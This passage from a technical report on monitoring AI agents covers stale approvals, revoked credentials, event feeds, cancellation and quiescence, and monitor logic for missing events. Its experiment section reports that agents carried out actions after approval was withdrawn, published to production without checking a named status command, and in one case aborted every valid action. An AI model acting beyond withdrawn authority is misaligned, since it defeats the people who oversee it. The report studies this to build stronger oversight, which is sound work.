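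None of the five involves a finished task, but in each, as with finished tasks, an event that should have ended the approval didn't. A monitor can add that event to the terminating set, so that rewriting the script ends the approval to run it. If the trace doesn't record edits, the monitor can save a fingerprint of the script at approval and check the script against it when the command runs. OpenClaw's fix similarly compares the script with a snapshot taken at approval.

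In the other twelve advisories, the approval never covered the action, and nothing changed between the two. For example, Cursor showed users a command but hid its arguments, and OpenClaw treated approval of a run on one machine as permission for a run on another. In Claude Code, a user could approve a plugin at a specific version and get the latest code from a branch with the same name.

No terminating event would have prevented these faults, because no approval for those actions ever began. The repair is to make the fluent more specific:

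```
too broad:  approved(command)
better:     approved(command, arguments, folder, machine)
```

The vendors' classifications show the same division. They labelled four of the five faults, and none of the twelve, as a race between checking a fact and using it. The counts don't show how common each fault is, because the sample contains only published advisories that met Santos-Grueiro's criteria. The closest match to A17 is a 2024 bug outside the seventeen, which let the build server Jenkins rerun a script after someone had revoked the script's approval.

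Agent frameworks can leave similar gaps. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands software kit both run an approved call without rereading the approval policy or the outside state. OpenAI's Agents kit ties the decision to the particular call and a fingerprint of its arguments. This guards against a swapped argument, but the fingerprint of `sh ./script.sh` stays the same when the contents of the script change. Santos-Grueiro proposes fixing both kinds of fault with commit-time authorization, which checks the approval again as the action takes effect.

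### The case for letting approvals last

If every approval ended with its task, a developer might have to approve the same test command several times a day. Users who see too many prompts may also stop reading them. GitLab's *Duo should remember command/tool approvals* proposes reducing repeated prompts in its AI assistant, Duo. In one version, Duo would remember the exact command a user approved and skip the prompt only for that command. Zhou and Zhang argue more generally that several tool calls may carry out one decision by the user, so a new call doesn't need a new approval if it is within the scope of that decision and the decision's conditions still hold.

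This is a good argument for approvals that cover a kind of action, such as running the project's tests, which makes as much sense after a task closes as before. It is a poor one for A17, which covers a single release and has no use once that release is out. Even for routine commands, remembering the exact text of the command is not always enough, as the rewritten script in OpenClaw shows.

A monitor can treat standing permissions and approvals for a particular job as two types of fluent. A standing permission lasts until someone removes it or a fact it depends on changes, while an approval for a particular job also ends with that job. The approver should choose the type, because the way products store approvals is a poor guide. Claude Code keeps an approval for file edits until the session ends but can save one for a shell command indefinitely, although a shell command can delete files or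 publish code. If a user once told the agent not to ask again about a deployment command, the saved rule explains why no prompt appeared but doesn't show that anyone approved today's release.

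## Credentials deleted and permissions revoked outside the trace

In the release example, the trace contains neither the deletion of credential K3 nor the withdrawal of approval A17. When the agent tries to use K3, the service will normally reject it, leaving a failed call in the trace. But if the deployment service never checks A17, it will deploy anyway, and the trace will show a successful deployment.

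### A credential that someone else removed

A failed call is evidence that a credential has stopped working, but it comes after the fact. If the agent last used credential K3 successfully at 10:30 and a service rejects it at 16:00, K3 could have stopped working at any time between the two calls. The monitor should record the whole interval, because a rule may depend on whether K3 was live at noon. It should also check why the call failed, since a timeout doesn't show that the credential is gone.

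Rotation, the routine replacement of one credential with another, causes no failure if the software running the agent fetches the replacement automatically. The monitor then still lists K3 as live and has no record of the credential now in use. An unfamiliar credential in a successful call therefore suggests that an older one has ended.

An administrator can also end an agent's access without touching the agent's own credentials. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) describes an agent that schedules a data export before its organisation revokes a grant to the agent's manager. The export must not go ahead if the agent's permission came only through the manager, but it may if the organisation had also given the agent permission directly. The same people and agents have access before the revocation in both cases, so a monitor can't distinguish the cases afterwards unless it stores who granted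 each permission as well as who has access.

Choi and colleagues calculate how much memory a monitor needs to track permissions. In their model, an organisation gives a permission to some of *N* people or agents, who can pass it on. Each has the permission as long as a chain of grants connects them to the organisation. If nobody can revoke a grant, *N* bits are enough to record who has access. With revocation, at least 2^(*N*(*N*−1)/2) different sets of grants can connect the same parties and still require different decisions later. For ten parties that is 2^45 sets, which take only 45 bits to tell apart, so storage is easy. The difficulty is that the monitor needs a record of every grant, including grants between people the agent never deals with.

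A language model that reads a summary of events is a poor substitute for that record. Choi and colleagues gave four models pairs of cases with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers. With a 256-token extract of the events, the models got both answers right in at most 2 of 16 pairs. Adding a trusted "allow" or "deny" for the current request raised that to 15 or 16 pairs. A monitor built on a language model should therefore look up the decision.

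The same issue could affect A17. If the organisation removes the release manager's power to approve releases, its policy may end A17 even though nobody withdraws the approval. The terminating set would then need to include the removal of that power, and the approval record would need to include the manager's name.

### Whether the agent notices a withdrawal

When a manager withdraws an approval that the deployment service doesn't check, no call fails. Santos-Grueiro tested whether a capable agent would check the approval again before acting, using five models on 18 tasks that each ended in a lasting change to a local service. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held.

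After the agent's first preparation or write, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on, such as the version of a record. In some runs the agent got no signal, in some it got a notice with the result of its preparation, and in others it had a tool throughout that could report the current status. Each task had two such changes, so each model had 36 runs per arrangement. A separate program used the services' logs to determine which changes were unauthorised. The table shows how many runs completed the task through an unauthorised change when the service did not enforce the approval itself.

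| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs that queried the status tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider refused some of the requests. The figures for runs without a signal partly reflect the design, since in 22 of the 36 runs the agent had no tool that could reveal the change. In the other 14, an ordinary read would have revealed it, but GPT still completed the task without authority 8 times, Sonnet 9 times and Gemma 13 times.

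The status tool helped only the model that used it regularly. GPT queried it after the change in 34 runs and made 2 unauthorised completions, while Sonnet queried it in 12 and made 22. A notice worked much better, but only if it arrived before the model sent the write. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the model had sent the write together with the preparation, so no notice could reach it first. The samples are small, so Sonnet's zero failures in 36 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

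Longer coding tasks gave a similar result. GPT, Fable and Sonnet fixed bugs in a software library, passed the tests and published the code. When the owner silently revoked the approval to publish and the publishing service didn't check it, the models published to production in all 12 runs. In 12 matching runs where the service did check, it blocked publishing to production. The instructions named a command for checking the approval's status, but no model used it before first trying to publish.

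A task's score may not reveal the problem either. Santos-Grueiro took three customer service tasks from the agent benchmark τ-bench (changing an address, processing a return and cancelling an order) and added an account permission that the owner could revoke. When the revocation came just before the agent's first change to the database, Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made the unauthorised change in all three of their runs. The official scorer gave full credit each time because it compares only the contents of the database. When those four models queried the permission's status and learned of the revocation, they did not make the change in any run.

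Explicit warnings can also make an agent too cautious. In another test, a program told each model whether its evidence was still valid, and the model had to commit or abort without checking further. GPT committed only 4 of 215 actions flagged as invalid, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones. Qwen committed 207 of the flagged actions.

A monitor therefore can't treat an agent's lack of objection, or the success of its task, as evidence that an approval still holds. It should notify the agent of any withdrawal it detects, because most of the models responded well to a timely notice. An approval can still be withdrawn after the agent last checked it, so the service also has to verify it at the commit point.

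### Event feeds that can carry an ending

When something other than the agent ends a state, the monitor needs information from the service where that happened. An audit log is the simplest source, and the monitor can reread it after an outage. However, its entries may arrive too late for a decision that is about to take effect, as AWS's delays show.

A webhook is a request that a service sends to a registered address when a chosen event occurs. It can be faster than a log, but if the monitor is down when the request arrives, the event may be lost. The builder needs to find out whether and for how long the service retries, and whether it keeps a list of past events.

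In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops standards for digital identity, announced three final specifications that standardize such messages. The Shared Signals Framework defines how one system sends security events to another. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events about sessions, such as "session revoked", and RISC covers changes to account security. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID CAEP 1.0* mentions "human or robotic users", so it isn't limited to people.

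What products must support is less settled. A February 2026 draft of the OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) describes use cases for revoked sessions and changed credentials, but a product can comply without supporting all of them. The profile went out for final review in July. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the working group decided on 15 September to revise it and restart the review. A builder should therefore ask which events a product sends, even if the vendor says it supports CAEP.

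The framework itself leaves several ways for a monitor to miss an ending. In the OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Framework* (2025), the monitor would be a receiver, and it would get events from the credential service over a stream. The builder should check four things:

- **Event types.** The service may send fewer types than the monitor asked for. The `events_delivered` field lists the ones it will send.
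- **Subjects.** The monitor can ask for events about a particular account, but the service may ignore the request and still answer "200 OK".
- **Stream status.** A paused stream should hold events for later but may drop some. A disabled stream holds none. The service must send a message before it pauses or disables a stream.
- **Inactivity.** A service can set a time limit after which it may pause, disable or delete an unused stream. If the service pushes events to the monitor, receiving them doesn't count as activity, so the monitor has to call the service's management interface from time to time.

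Even if events are kept during a pause, they may not give the full history. The service may omit earlier events about an account if later ones have made them obsolete. If someone revokes a permission and restores it during the pause, the monitor may never receive a record of the revocation.

Revocations may be rare, so a quiet stream could be working normally or broken. The monitor can check by requesting a verification event containing a string of its choice. If the string comes back over the stream, delivery works. This doesn't show that the service accepted the request for events about K3, because a verification event is about the stream itself. Revoking a test credential is a better check of that. Comparing the monitor's list of credentials with the service's own can also reveal deletions that the stream missed.

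Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* gives near real time as the goal for critical events, though they may take up to 15 minutes to spread. That is still shorter than the earlier delay in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for software teams, where access could last up to an hour after someone disabled an account (Microsoft, 2025). Coverage varies by product, and in the Power Platform version of Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, only the data service Dataverse is listed as supporting the feature.

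Tokens in sessions that use continuous access evaluation can last up to 28 hours instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes, because revocation events are supposed to end them sooner (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365*, 2026). If the event never reaches the service that accepts the token, access that would have lapsed within 90 minutes could last for more than a day.

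For the release team, the session and credential events could cover K3 but not A17 or H2. The framework can carry other event types, so the approval service could define one for withdrawals or send a webhook. With a delay of up to 15 minutes, notice of the 15:00 withdrawal would arrive before the 16:00 deployment, but notice of a withdrawal at 15:50 might not.

### When a revoked credential still works

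A monitor can also end a fluent too early. A deletion record shows that someone deleted a credential, but parts of the service may keep accepting it. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, measured this for Google API keys, which programs use to call Google's services. In each of ten trials, Leon deleted a key, then sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes.

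The deleted keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another, so a single rejected request would have been weak evidence that the key had stopped working. Google's newer Gemini keys stopped working about a minute after deletion, and service account keys after about 5 seconds. Google first declined to fix the delay, then reopened the report on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority bug.

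Leon advises users to assume that a deleted Google API key works for another 30 minutes. In the release example, `exists(K3)` should become false at the deletion, but a fluent that tracks whether K3 still works should not. If K3 were a Google API key and the cleanup job deleted it at 15:50, the agent might still be able to use it at 16:00.

Approvals need the same distinction. When the manager withdraws A17, the agent loses its permission to deploy but may keep the ability. If it queued a deployment at 14:50 and the queue doesn't recheck approvals, the deployment can still go out at 16:00. The monitor should therefore end `approved(A17)` at 15:00 without concluding that no deployment can follow. Zhou and Zhang note that a cached result can likewise remain available after an agent loses access to the source.

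### What a cancellation, an exit and a revocation establish

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) compares the events that a monitor might take as proof that an agent has stopped.

| Event in the trace | What it establishes | What may still act |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement of a cancellation | A task service accepted the cancellation or tried to carry it out | The underlying work, its subtasks, prepared changes and messages already sent |
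| Process exit | One process ended | Remote tasks, credentials, scheduled triggers and queued jobs |
| Token revocation | The issuer no longer accepts that token, subject to its own rules | Tokens derived from it, cached permissions and work already accepted |

An agent's actions can still take effect after the controller has received confirmation of the cancellation, revoked the agent's token and seen the local process exit. In one of their examples, the agent reserves something with an outside provider and puts a message in a queue before all three happen. Because the queue has already accepted the message, a remote worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a lasting change.

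Shutting down the worker would prevent this, but the worker may also have a valid job from someone else. Zhu and Wang therefore aim to stop only what depends on one original grant of authority, which they call a root. Their term for success is root-scoped quiescence, meaning that the withdrawn grant can no longer cause any new protected change. The procedure has four parts:

1. A central ledger retires the grant, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it.
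2. Each service that can make a protected change installs a fence, a rule that rejects later attempts under the retired grant.
3. Each service accounts for work that began under the grant. The work must have ended, have committed before the fence, or continue under a separate valid grant.
4. The services match every message sent between them with a record of what happened to it.

The last part matters because two services can both correctly report an empty queue while a message is travelling from one to the other.

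The procedure has three possible outcomes. For A17, with a deployment queued at 14:50 and the approval withdrawn at 15:00, they might look like this:

| Outcome | Meaning | Example for A17 |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | The evidence is complete and nothing can still act under the grant | The deployment service has removed the job and rejects any other under A17, and no other route exists |
| Not quiescent | Reliable evidence shows that something can still act | The job is still in the queue |
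| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory | The deployment service doesn't answer or can't list its queue |

An indeterminate result never becomes quiescent just because time passes without news. If a service offers no way to query its work, block it or limit how long it can last, the result must stay indeterminate. As in the release example, two situations can look identical from the outside.

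Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 cases. In both cases that used only a cancellation, the system acknowledged the cancellation and then accepted an already scheduled change. Retiring the grant without installing a fence let the same kind of change through. When the grant was retired and a fence installed, the system rejected the change in both basic cases, after a restart, and when a process tried to act on old data. Two other cases had missing evidence and ended as indeterminate.

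All 17 cases produced the outcomes the researchers had specified in advance. A separately written checker confirmed every outcome and rejected 44 records altered to hide errors. This is good evidence that the program follows its design, but not that it works with real services, because the changes were harmless local records and no outside provider took part. Zhu and Wang analysed process exit and token revocation on paper but did not run them as comparisons. The guarantee also assumes that every protected change passes through a listed service, so a service left off the list could still act after a quiescent result.

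A monitor that only reads a trace can't install fences, but it can avoid inferring more than an event establishes. When it sees a cancellation, it can end the fluent for the running task and keep a separate fluent for each queued job, derived token and reservation it knows about. Each of these fluents needs its own terminating event, such as the queue's confirmation that it has removed the job.

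## Whether a stale state hides a violation or raises a false alarm

At 16:00 in the release example, the monitor wrongly treats approval A17, credential K3 and hold H2 as true. The effect of each error depends on the rule that uses the fluent. A fluent has positive polarity in a rule if making it true can only help the agent satisfy the rule, and negative polarity if making it true can only put the agent in breach. Because the monitor wrongly treats a stale fluent as true, the error can hide a violation where the polarity is positive and raise a false alarm where it is negative.

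The team might apply these three rules:

```
deploy      -> approved(A17)      deploy only while approved
deploy      -> NOT held(H2)       no deployment during a hold
task_closes -> NOT exists(K3)     no credential live when the task closes
```

| Rule | Time of check | Polarity of the stale fluent | Monitor's verdict | Correct verdict | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy only while approved | 16:00 | A17, positive | Kept | Violated | Missed violation |
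| No deployment during a hold | 16:00 | H2, negative | Violated | Kept | False alarm |
| No credential live when the task closes | 13:00 | K3, negative | Violated | Kept | False alarm |

A fluent's polarity can differ between rules. If the team also required every deployment to use a live credential, K3 would have positive polarity in that rule, and the same missed deletion would hide a violation.

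When a monitor misses the event that begins a fluent, the fluent is wrongly false, and the errors are the reverse of those a stale fluent causes: rules that require the fluent raise false alarms, and rules that forbid an action while it holds miss violations. Kekatos and colleagues replayed runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. Its traces contain no approval events, so rules requiring approval before risky actions treated every such action as unapproved and flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In the banking tasks, where ordinary work involves moving money, the rules flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

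### A justified alarm with the wrong reason

The monitor flags the 16:00 deployment, which did break a rule, but the alarm cites the hold, H2. An engineer investigates, finds that someone lifted the hold at noon, and dismisses the alarm. The missing approval goes unnoticed because the monitor showed A17 as in force.

Repairing only one of the two fluents can make this worse. If the team connects the incident system, H2 correctly ends at 12:00, and the monitor no longer flags the deployment. That flag was a false alarm, but it was the only thing that drew attention to an unapproved deployment.

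The monitor should therefore give a separate verdict for each rule and list the fluents that verdict depends on, with the last evidence for each fluent. An alarm about H2 could include the line "A17: approved at 09:00, no later evidence". Dismissing the alarm should resolve only the verdict on the rule about holds.

### Finding the polarity in a longer rule

A fluent has positive polarity if an even number of negations apply to it, including zero, and negative polarity if the number is odd. Being on the left side of an arrow counts as one negation, because `A -> B` means `(NOT A) OR B`. The operators "once" and "since" add none.

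A program can do this by moving every negation inwards until it applies directly to a single fact. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, and Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, both rewrite their rules this way. After the rewrite, a fact has positive polarity if it appears only without a negation, and negative polarity if it appears only with one.

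Some facts appear both ways. Suppose the job must have exactly one live credential, either K3 or its replacement K4:

```
(exists(K3) OR exists(K4)) AND NOT (exists(K3) AND exists(K4))
```

The rule requires exactly one credential, so its first half requires at least one and its second half allows at most one. K3 has positive polarity in the first half and negative polarity in the second, so a stale K3 can cause either error. If the cleanup job deletes K3 and nothing replaces it, the monitor counts one credential when there are none and misses a violation. If the service issues K4 as it deletes K3, the monitor counts two credentials when there is one and raises a false alarm. Splitting the rule into "at least one" and "at most one" remedies this because K3 has a single polarity in each.

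### Why the error can go only one way

Let R be a rule in which the fluent F has only positive polarity. Let F′ be the monitor's version, which is true whenever F is true and perhaps at other times too. If false counts as less than true, then:

```
F ≤ F′ at every time   implies   R(F) ≤ R(F′) at every time
```

Replacing F with F′ can only change some values from false to true. If an input to AND, OR, "once" or "since" changes that way, the output either stays the same or also changes from false to true. NOT reverses the direction, and a second NOT restores it. The verdict can therefore change only from violated to kept after an even number of negations, and only from kept to violated after an odd number. A rule whose verdict can change in only one direction is monotone in the fluent.

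This tells the team which verdicts to trust. If the only possible error is that A17 is stale, an alarm from the approval rule is always real, but the absence of an alarm is little proof that the rule was followed. If the only possible error is that H2 is stale, an alarm from the rule about holds may be false, but when the monitor finds no breach, there was none.

The same argument applies one step earlier, where events determine the fluent. Under the rule of inertia, a fluent holds if an event began it and *no* event has ended it, so terminating events have negative polarity. Missing them can only keep the fluent true for too long. If the monitor also misses initiating events, the fluent can be wrongly true or wrongly false, and neither kind of verdict is safe.

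The survey *Uncertainty in runtime verification* (Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, 2023) explains that inexact clocks raise a similar problem. If a timestamp may be wrong by up to δ, a monitor can replace "p happens now" with "p happens within δ of now", which is true at least as often. If p appears in the rule only with negative polarity and the rule passes with this wider condition, the rule also passes for every possible set of true times.

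### An upper and a lower estimate

Because overestimating a fluent is safe for some rules and unsafe for others, the monitor should keep two estimates of it. The upper estimate is true unless the monitor has evidence that the fluent is false. The lower estimate is true only if the monitor has evidence that the fluent holds now. The real value always lies between them:

```
lower(F) ≤ F ≤ upper(F)
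```

Inertia gives the upper estimate, as long as the monitor detects every beginning and accepts no false endings. The lower estimate must become false as soon as the fluent could have ended unseen. For A17, that is immediately after 09:00, because the manager can withdraw it at any time without a log entry. A reading from the approval service makes the lower estimate true at the moment of the reading, and how long to rely on it afterwards is a policy choice.

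Which estimate is safe depends on the polarity and on which error the team wants to rule out. To miss no violations, the monitor uses the lower estimate where the polarity is positive and the upper one where it is negative. To raise only alarms that are certain, it does the opposite. In the release example, the lower estimate of each fluent is false at the time of the check and the upper estimate is true, which gives these verdicts:

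| Rule | Miss no violations | Raise only certain alarms | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy only while approved | Lower A17: violated | Upper A17: kept | Violated |
| No deployment during a hold | Upper H2: violated | Lower H2: kept | Kept |
| No credential live when the task closes | Upper K3: violated | Lower K3: kept | Kept |

The original monitor used the upper estimate everywhere, so it hid the missing approval and raised two false alarms, the worst result for all three rules. Each column contains errors, but not the kind it is meant to avoid. To catch every violation of the rule about exactly one credential, a monitor needs both estimates of K3, the lower to check "at least one" and the upper to check "at most one".

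The verdict is certain when the two columns agree. They differ in every row here, so the evidence doesn't determine the verdict.

### Evaluating a rule with unknown facts

A monitor can represent this with a third truth value, unknown. In Ferrando and Malvone's example, a rover inspects barrels at a nuclear site. A standard monitor makes the closed-world assumption, so it treats a barrel as intact because no cut appears in the trace. Ferrando and Malvone instead replace each fact with a pair like the two estimates, "known to be true" and "known to be false". If neither applies, the fact is unknown.

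*Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) combines the three values using strong Kleene logic, in which NOT unknown is unknown.

| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | A -> B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | unknown | unknown | true | unknown |
| false | unknown | false | unknown | true |
| unknown | true | unknown | true | true |
| unknown | false | false | unknown | unknown |
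| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

An unknown input doesn't always make the result unknown. At 14:00 there is no deployment, so `deploy -> approved(A17)` is true whatever the state of A17. At 16:00 the agent deploys, and the result is unknown. The table below shows the results if the team combines two of its rules into `deploy -> (approved(A17) AND NOT held(H2))` and the monitor then learns more about the situation at 16:00.

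| What the monitor learns | approved(A17) | held(H2) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the trace | unknown | unknown | Unknown |
| An engineer lifted H2 | unknown | false | Unknown |
| The manager withdrew A17 | false | unknown | Violated |
| Both | false | false | Violated |

The second row covers the dismissed alarm. When the engineer reports that the hold is gone, the verdict stays unknown because nobody has confirmed the approval.

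Basin and colleagues show that filling a gap never reverses a true or false verdict, so only unknown verdicts can change as late messages arrive. Their prototype handled hundreds of events per second, with messages arriving out of order. But the guarantee holds only if the monitor has evidence for every fact it records as true or false. If it records `approved(A17)` as true at 16:00 merely because no withdrawal has arrived, later evidence can overturn the verdict. Each fact also needs a time, because A17 can be in force at 09:00 and not at 16:00 without contradiction.

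Kleene logic can return unknown when the answer is certain, because it ignores connections between facts. Suppose the credential service swaps K3 for K4 in a single step, but the monitor has no record of exactly when. Each credential's status is unknown for the period in which the swap could have happened, so the rule that exactly one credential must be live also evaluates to unknown, even though exactly one is live throughout. A monitor that includes a description of how the swap works can reach the right answer. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring Under Uncertainties and Assumptions* describes a method that uses such declared assumptions to get more precise verdicts.

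### Monitors that allow for lost events

One way to keep those connections is to track every state the system could be in. Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer (2020), in *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams*, illustrate this with a program that steps through a collection and must not fetch the next item after the collection has changed. Suppose the trace reads "create, two lost events, update, next". The last two events break the rule whatever the lost ones were, so the monitor can report a violation. If the trace reads "create, next, next, update, one lost event", the lost event may have been another "update", which is allowed, or a "next", which is not, so the monitor keeps both possibilities.

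A builder can make two kinds of monitor from the same set of possible states. One reports a violation only if every possible state is a violation, so it never raises a false alarm. The other reports a violation if any possible state is one, so it never misses a violation. Kushwaha and colleagues call the first "complete" and the second "sound", but usage varies. Taleb and colleagues call a monitor "sound" if its verdicts are correct and "complete" if it always reaches a definite verdict. A builder comparing tools should therefore check which error each one rules out.

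Kushwaha and colleagues prove that their first monitor catches as many violations as possible without false alarms. They tested it in simulation on 26 programming rules, using random traces of 5 to 10 events. When monitoring had a 10% chance of pausing at each step and missed about 3 events per pause, the monitor detected between 60% and 95% of violations, depending on the rule. With a 30% chance and about 6 events per pause, it detected between 15% and 71%. The monitor was given the number of events missed in each pause, which the release team doesn't know.

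Some events let a monitor recover after a gap because they lead to the same state whatever state the monitor was in before. Taleb and colleagues describe work by Joshi and others that searches a rule for such events. In the release example, a recorded "hold placed" would show that a hold is in force from then on, but not whether one was in force when a deployment happened during the gap.

Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information*, represent a gap as every combination of events that could have happened in it, and carry that uncertainty through each calculation. One of their examples adds up values since the last reset. If a value of 3 arrives after a gap, the monitor can determine that the total has changed but not what it is. After the next reset, the total is exact again. The method's definite verdicts are correct,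 although combining several operations can lose precision. Leucker and colleagues designed it for monitoring low-level embedded software, where they consider it reasonable to assume that the monitor can detect exactly when information stops and when it becomes reliable again.

A single event can also be uncertain. Taleb, Khoury and Hallé, in *Runtime Verification Under Access Restrictions*, replace an uncertain event with the set of events it could have been and run the monitor on every resulting trace. Their method gives the possible verdicts and the share of traces that lead to each one. If a log entry could be either "withdraw A17" or "view A17", half the possible traces contain a withdrawal. The probability of a withdrawal is 50% only if the two events are equally likely, and people probably view approvals far more often than they withdraw them.

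Methods with a statistical model can take such differences into account. Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2026), in *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*, imagine a Mars rover that expects a message from Earth every 30 minutes. While the rover is driving itself, 90% of messages are routine pings and 3% are orders to stop. If a message doesn't arrive, the rover can infer that it probably missed a ping. It can tell that a message is missing because messages follow a schedule. Managers don't withdraw approvals on a schedule, so a monitor can't detect a lost withdrawal this way. Computing overhead can be another obstacle. Bartocci and Grosu report that their first method of estimating a program's state often added more than ten times the overhead of monitoring the events themselves, and they later developed approximations with less overhead.

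### Policies over incomplete logs

Garg and colleagues work with audit logs, which a program checks after the fact, and their example is the US health privacy law HIPAA. They treat every fact as true, false or unknown, and distinguish four reasons for an unknown. All four have counterparts in agent monitoring:

| Kind of incompleteness | Meaning | Counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | The fact needs human judgement | Whether the task is really complete |
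| Future | The fact isn't settled yet | Whether the agent will delete K3 before the task closes |
| Spatial | Another system has the record | An engineer lifts H2 in the incident system |
| Past | The log omits a moment that mattered | The manager withdraws A17 without a log entry |

Their algorithm checks as much of a policy as the log allows and returns the rest, which they call the residual policy. If the monitor knows that the agent deployed at 16:00 and that H2 had ended, the combined rule reduces to this:

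```
approved(A17, 16:00)
```

This is more useful than "unknown" because someone can ask the approval service about it. As more information arrives, the algorithm runs again on what remains. Garg and colleagues estimate that it could automatically settle every fact in 17 of HIPAA's 84 clauses on sending information, and at least 80% of the facts in another 24. People would have to settle the rest.

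*Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues, 2016) likewise divides compliance into "strong" and "conditional" when the log of a business process is incomplete. A release team could use a similar distinction in its reports, listing deployments that are compliant only if A17 was still in force separately from those with confirmed approval.

### What each method must know in advance

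All of these methods need a description of what the monitor may have missed, and they differ in how detailed it has to be.

| Method | What it must know | Where a team might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking every possible state | Which events can vanish, and what trace they leave, such as a count | The inventory of endings, and sequence numbers |
| Abstract event streams | When each gap starts and ends | Records of when monitoring was off |
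| Sets of possible events | What each unclear entry could mean | The documentation of the logging system |
| Three-valued logs | Which facts the log can't settle | The inventory of endings |
| Statistical models | Where the gaps are, and how likely each event is | Complete traces from earlier runs |

Sequence numbers show how an incomplete description can mislead. Basin and colleagues note that a monitor can use them to establish that nothing happened between two events, and so close the gap. If the software running the agent numbers only its own events, the trace will have no missing numbers between 10:00 and 13:00, even though a cleanup job deleted K3 and an engineer lifted H2 in that time. The numbers show only that no event from that software is missing. A monitor that treated them as covering every system would wrongly change both fluents from unknown to true.

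No method in the table handles an ending that is missing from the model. The trace records that the task closed at 13:00, but the terminating set for A17 omits that event. A monitor that tracks every possible state still has only one state for A17 after the event, "approved". An abstract stream has no gap there, and a three-valued log does not mark the fact as unknown. The monitor then gives a definite verdict, which may be wrong.

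*Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes by Bollig (2026), explains that a monitor may return true or false only if that verdict is correct for every run of the system that fits the observations. These runs come from a model of the system, so the monitor can't account for an unseen event that ends a state unless the model includes it.

A monitor that allows for a missed ending avoids unjustified verdicts, but it may still be unable to tell whether a violation occurred. Bollig gives examples of systems with hidden errors. In one, a visible signal follows two steps later, so an observer soon learns of the error. In another, the signal always comes but may take any length of time. In a third, the system looks the same with or without the error, so no observer can ever detect it. The deletion of K3 resembles the second case if the agent eventually tries to use the credential and the service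 rejects it. The withdrawal of A17 resembles the third because the deployment service doesn't check approvals.

Kushwaha and colleagues' framework includes a "silent drop" model, in which any number of events of the listed types may have been lost, with no record of how many. If the team lists withdrawals, the monitor has to treat both "approved" and "not approved" as possible from the moment the manager gives A17. A new approval doesn't resolve this, because someone could have withdrawn it too. The monitor that avoids false alarms would then never report an unapproved deployment, and the one that catches every violation would report every deployment, even on days when nobody withdrew anything.

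## Choosing what the monitor assumes when it hears nothing

If withdrawals can go missing, a trace can't show whether approval A17 is still in force when the agent deploys at 16:00. The monitor must therefore use a default, which is the value it gives a fluent when it has had no new evidence for a while. The fluent can persist until an event ends it, lapse after a set time, or become unknown, in which case the monitor asks whether it still holds. The table applies each default to the release example, with a four-hour limit for lapsing and for becoming unknown.

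| Default | A17, approved at 09:00 | H2, placed at 10:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Persist until ended | In force, so the monitor misses the violation | In force, so the monitor raises a false alarm |
| Lapse after four hours | Ended at 13:00, so the monitor reports the violation | Ended at 14:00, so the monitor raises no alarm |
| Become unknown and ask | The manager reports the withdrawal, so the monitor reports the violation | The engineer reports that the hold is gone, so the monitor raises no alarm |

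Lapsing gives the right verdict on H2 only by luck. If the engineer had kept the hold in place all day, the trace would have been the same, and the monitor would have passed a deployment during an incident.

A default is fail-safe if its mistakes cause a delay or an unnecessary question rather than real harm. Permissions such as A17 should therefore lapse, and prohibitions such as H2 should persist. For K3, the default depends on the fluent's polarity in each rule, so the same credential may need to lapse for one rule and persist for another.

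Asking is more accurate than either assumption, but the monitor also needs a rule for when nobody replies. Zhu and Wang's rule that silence never counts as success applies here too, so without a reply, the monitor should treat A17 as ended and H2 as in force.

### How likely it is that a fluent is stale

The longer a monitor goes without evidence about an approval, the more likely it is that the approval has ended unnoticed. A simple model puts a number on this. Suppose that approvals end at a constant rate of *r* per day, that the log records a share *c* of those endings, and that the monitor last had evidence for the approval *t* days ago. The chance that the approval has lasted until now is:

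```
x = exp(-r*t)
```

The monitor will have no record of an ending in two situations. Either the approval is still in force, which has probability x, or it ended and the log missed it, which has probability (1 - c)(1 - x). The fluent is stale only if the log missed an ending, so:

```
                                (1 - c)(1 - x)
P(stale, given no record) = ----------------------
                              x + (1 - c)(1 - x)
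```

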